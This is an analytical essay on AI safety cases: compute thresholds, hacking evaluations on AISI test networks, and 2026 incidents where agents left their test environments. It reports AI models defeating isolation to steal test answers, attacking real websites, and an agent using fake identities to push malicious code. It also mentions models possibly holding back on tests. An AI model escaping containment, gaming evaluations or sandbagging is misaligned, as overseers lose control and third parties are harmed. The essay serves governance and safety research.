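The training that teaches models to reason in this way also works well over slow links. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating attempts at problems, and the computers doing this can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI reports that training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, used more than 800 scattered machines, and that the network generating attempts did four times as much computation as the machines updating the weights.

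### A filter for scrutiny or a measure of safety

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that training computation is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that regulators should use thresholds as a first filter to decide which models need closer scrutiny. They argue against relying on computation alone to decide what precautions a model needs. A developer can estimate training computation before the run begins, and outsiders can check it, whereas tests for dangerous abilities are expensive and require a model to test.

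In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the thresholds governments have adopted are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker would prefer thresholds that move over time, combined with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler's argument is a good reason for governments to have a compute threshold. A government needs some way to choose which of thousands of models to examine, and a rough filter that catches most of the largest ones is better than none. The EU AI Act partly follows this approach, since a developer can contest the presumption and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But a filter is useful only if somebody examines the models it selects and keeps looking for those it misses. Hooker's objection defeats a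 developer's argument that its model is safe because it used less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, since V3 used less than that and still matched leading models that used more.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sensibly propose that training compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run would be enough to require strict treatment, but a small one would not exempt a model if tests or its intended use gave cause for concern.

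### Claims about hardware that remain sound

Someone who knows how many chips a developer has can still calculate the most training they could do. If N chips each perform at most F operations per second, then in t seconds

C ≤ N × F × t

Better algorithms and faster links can't raise this ceiling. Efficiency figures from Zhao and colleagues imply that an H800 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. A smuggler with 100 such chips could therefore perform at most about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, which is below the European threshold. Real training achieves much less; by the same calculation, DeepSeek's main training run used about a sixth of its chips' 8-bit peak.

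The weak point in the calculation is N, the number of chips, which has to include rented chips, smuggled chips and those at other sites. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* notes that there is no clear data on China's total of domestic, legally imported and smuggled chips. Location checks could help to confirm where registered chips are, but smuggled chips might not respond to them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Owners would then record what each chip had done, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

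A data centre of the size that leading developers use is still impossible to hide because of its power consumption and physical size. This does not apply to many small sites working together. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could use such sites to exceed current legal thresholds, though with a heavy loss of efficiency. Rahman therefore recommends registering smaller clusters, setting limits on their memory as well as their speed, and combining these measures with chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblower protection.

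A ceiling on training also doesn't limit what people can do with a model someone else has already trained. DeepSeek published V3's weights, and Zhao and colleagues report that the complete model can produce almost 20 tokens per second on a server that has a consumer graphics chip and costs about $10,000. A smuggler with far too few chips to train such a model would still have more than enough to run it.

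## Test results used as limits on what AI can do

A count of chips can show how much training someone could do, but not what the trained model can do. Developers test the model to find that out, and the results serve as the limit in an inability argument. That limit is an estimate of the model's capability, and in 2026 estimates of how well AI could hack went out of date within months.

### From a claim about hacking to a test score

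*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument's main claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues left "unacceptable" to judgement because nobody could reliably convert a test score into a probability of harm.

The developer begins with risk models, each specifying an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to examine at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

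Nobody can test a model on a real power grid, so the developer chooses "capture-the-flag" exercises as proxy tasks, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The developer also needs a threshold, such as the score a cybersecurity apprentice would reach without AI. If a non-expert using the model scores below it, the model has not raised the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

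The developer then runs the tests and argues that the testers drew out the model's full ability. To account for the most skilled attackers, the testers try many prompts, give the model software tools and train it on examples until further effort brings little improvement.

| Step | Capability estimate it relies on | A reason to doubt the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | Which harmful attacks need the least skill | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
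| Proxy tasks | How well the exercises predict success in a real attack | A developer in a hurry to release may choose tasks the model does badly |
| Threshold | How well people at each skill level score without AI | Volunteers in a study lack a real attacker's motives |
| Test results | How well the model scores under the chosen conditions | The testers may have made mistakes |
| Full ability | What the best attackers could get out of the model | States may have better training examples, or the model may hold back |

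Only the fourth row is a direct measurement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer lists dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the model has none of them. The paper cautions that this argument might not be sound even for near-term systems.

The developer can't design a test for a kind of attack that nobody has seen. For such attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, with a plan to revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. They note that harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them.

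The template assumes a human attacker whom the model helps. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated attacks by an AI acting on its own as speculative and left them to later research. Twenty months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face autonomously. A developer could have followed every step of the template without asking whether the model itself might be the attacker. As with covert channels, the argument depends on how complete the list of threats is, and Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

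### How little a few failures prove

Even a perfectly designed test leaves some doubt, because a model may fail on one run and succeed on the next. If it succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest success rate that still has a 5% chance of producing n failures is

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

A model that fails all 10 test runs could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and an attacker can keep trying. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 failures in a row. That would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run, the median cost of a successful attack in one recent test. A company can afford this, but more runs only reduce the uncertainty due to chance. They don't help if an attacker has a better way of using the model than the testers did.

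### AISI's test networks in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to take over the whole network, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

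The Last Ones test network had weak security, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The model failed on another network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the office part, so the failure provided little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

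*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 runs. It also doubled the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models beat it the first time AISI used it:

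| Model | Zero Energy runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives these times and quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that AISI had expected the network to hold for much longer.

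Some test conditions made the attack easier, and others made it harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold in the network. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking. However, the models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most real ones, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in.

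GPT-6.2 Astra had a head start in the test, and nobody tried to stop it. These conditions weaken the claim that it could break into a well-defended company from outside. If the model had failed, they would have strengthened an inability argument, because it would have failed even with help. A developer who wants to show inability should therefore make the test easier than a real attack.

An inability argument based on Zero Energy would have held for about one model release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. The failures are still evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

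The two Astra models also carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen before in its test networks. This makes the unfamiliar kinds of attack that Goemans and colleagues left to monitoring less hypothetical.

OpenAI now rates both Astra models at its highest level of cyber risk, so it can no longer argue that they are unable to help with serious attacks. It relies on safeguards instead, which is a control argument. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and may notice such a person before they succeed. The refusal rate is also a test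 result, and it can go out of date in the same way when someone finds a better method of getting round the safeguards.

### Agents that left their test environments

Testers have to let an AI agent attack practice systems while keeping it away from real ones. In July 2026 several organisations disclosed or discovered that they had failed to do this.

In the Hugging Face case, the models got around the controls OpenAI had set up to keep them off the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test (Fortune, 2026).

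Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents across six of them, the earliest in April, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to defeat any isolation. The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A similar misconfiguration at Irregular let OpenAI's models reach the internet on 29 July. CyberScoop reports that they broke into a real website, mistaking it for part of the test.

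In its own case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so there was no misconfigured connection and no escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. No agent tried to break into AISI's other systems, so the incident didn't test the barrier around those systems.

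| Case | What happened to the isolation | What the organisation changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The models defeated it | Stronger network and access protections, regular security tests, monitoring of chains of thought, a central process for incidents |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Misconfigured | Real-time monitoring, stronger test environments, stricter controls on training |
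| OpenAI, with Irregular | Misconfigured | A review of outside testing, including requests for internet access and rules for stopping a test |
| AISI | Internet access was deliberate | Finer network controls, monitoring during each run, checks that the agent can solve the task as intended |

The first two lists of changes come from OpenAI and from eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). Anthropic has also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents.

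Isolation is an engineered cap that can fail because it is misconfigured or because the model defeats it. Checking the connection before each run would catch a misconfiguration, however capable the model is. Stopping a model from defeating its isolation requires a barrier stronger than the model's hacking ability. The test is supposed to measure that ability, so testers need a cautious estimate of it before they begin.

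AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its security team stopped the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

In September AISI avoided this risk by using other AI models to simulate everything that GPT-6 Astra encountered, so none of its actions could harm a real person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. These findings depend on how closely the simulation resembles the real world.

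### What testing does better than a proof

Tests have an important advantage over the physical and mathematical limits in other safety cases because developers run them on the actual system, whereas the proofs for quantum key distribution described ideal detectors. Nobody has a theory that predicts from a model's design whether it can break into a network, so without tests a developer would have little evidence.

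Other people can also repeat a test or design their own. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on one set of hacking challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra at the easiest level, and from 17% to 39% at the "Hard" level. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite". Like AISI's results, these show that the ability rose sharply, and they also show that harder tests still exist. AISI can also correct its setup error. Its next version of Zero Energy will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do from a foothold.

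A single success proves that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, while failures only make it less likely that the model has the ability. For this reason, AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Tests are therefore very good at showing that an inability argument has failed, which is valuable if the developer has agreed beforehand what it will do in that case.

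### Adding a margin and an expiry date

A developer can allow for what the tests miss by acting before the model reaches the dangerous level. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds so that a modest improvement after the test doesn't immediately make the model dangerous. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model completed half of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, rather than all of them, Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached that threshold with its average of 16, before any model had taken over the whole network.

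The margin also has to last until the next test. Evidence given a one-year expiry date at the start of April 2026, before any model had finished The Last Ones, would not yet have expired when two models beat Zero Energy. The evidence should therefore also expire when the developer updates the model, gives it new tools or lets it run for longer. AISI stopped its April runs at 100 million tokens while the scores were still rising, so those results don't set a limit on what a model can do with a larger token budget. Developers could record such conditions in a safety case that lasts for the system's whole life, like those that Feakins and colleagues describe.

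Claims about what attackers can do need their own expiry dates, because attackers can use other companies' models. In AISI's 2025 tests, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, and AISI later found a smaller gap. If the older gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, a model that anyone could run without OpenAI's safeguards would match it between March and July 2027. AISI warns that its findings do not predict whether published models will repeat the most recent jumps. Still, a safety case that assumes attackers lack such a model should not run past early 2027 without a review.

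### A robot company that could not reuse an inability argument

Barrett and colleagues' August 2026 paper on understanding shows what a customer can do when a developer's inability argument is not good enough. Its fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in factories and laboratories, and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The team playing RobotCorp's staff tried to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that this model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

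That argument covered use inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about the quality of oversight. Barrett and colleagues also took the argument's threshold for severe harm to be above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million and the risk of injury very low. The team found serious defeaters that it could not answer.

It then changed the system and the decision. Only the product development team would use the agent, and the safety case would cover the robots' surroundings and RobotCorp's software development process, with extra controls in both. The company would decide whether to pay for more controls and evidence, but would not yet approve the agent for use.

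Barrett and colleagues examine three challenges to the claim that RobotCorp could withdraw the agent if something went wrong: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in AI capability during the period the claim covers, and code already in products customers have bought. An expiry date helps with the second challenge, but it doesn't remove faulty code from robots in customers' factories.

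A physical control on the robot, like the Therac-20's interlocks, could still protect people there. If hardware kept the arm's force too low to seriously injure anyone, it would work equally well against a programmer's mistake, faulty code from Gemini 2.5 and deliberate sabotage by a more capable successor. The company would therefore not have to estimate what the AI can do. The robot could still ruin a laboratory's samples or stop a production line.
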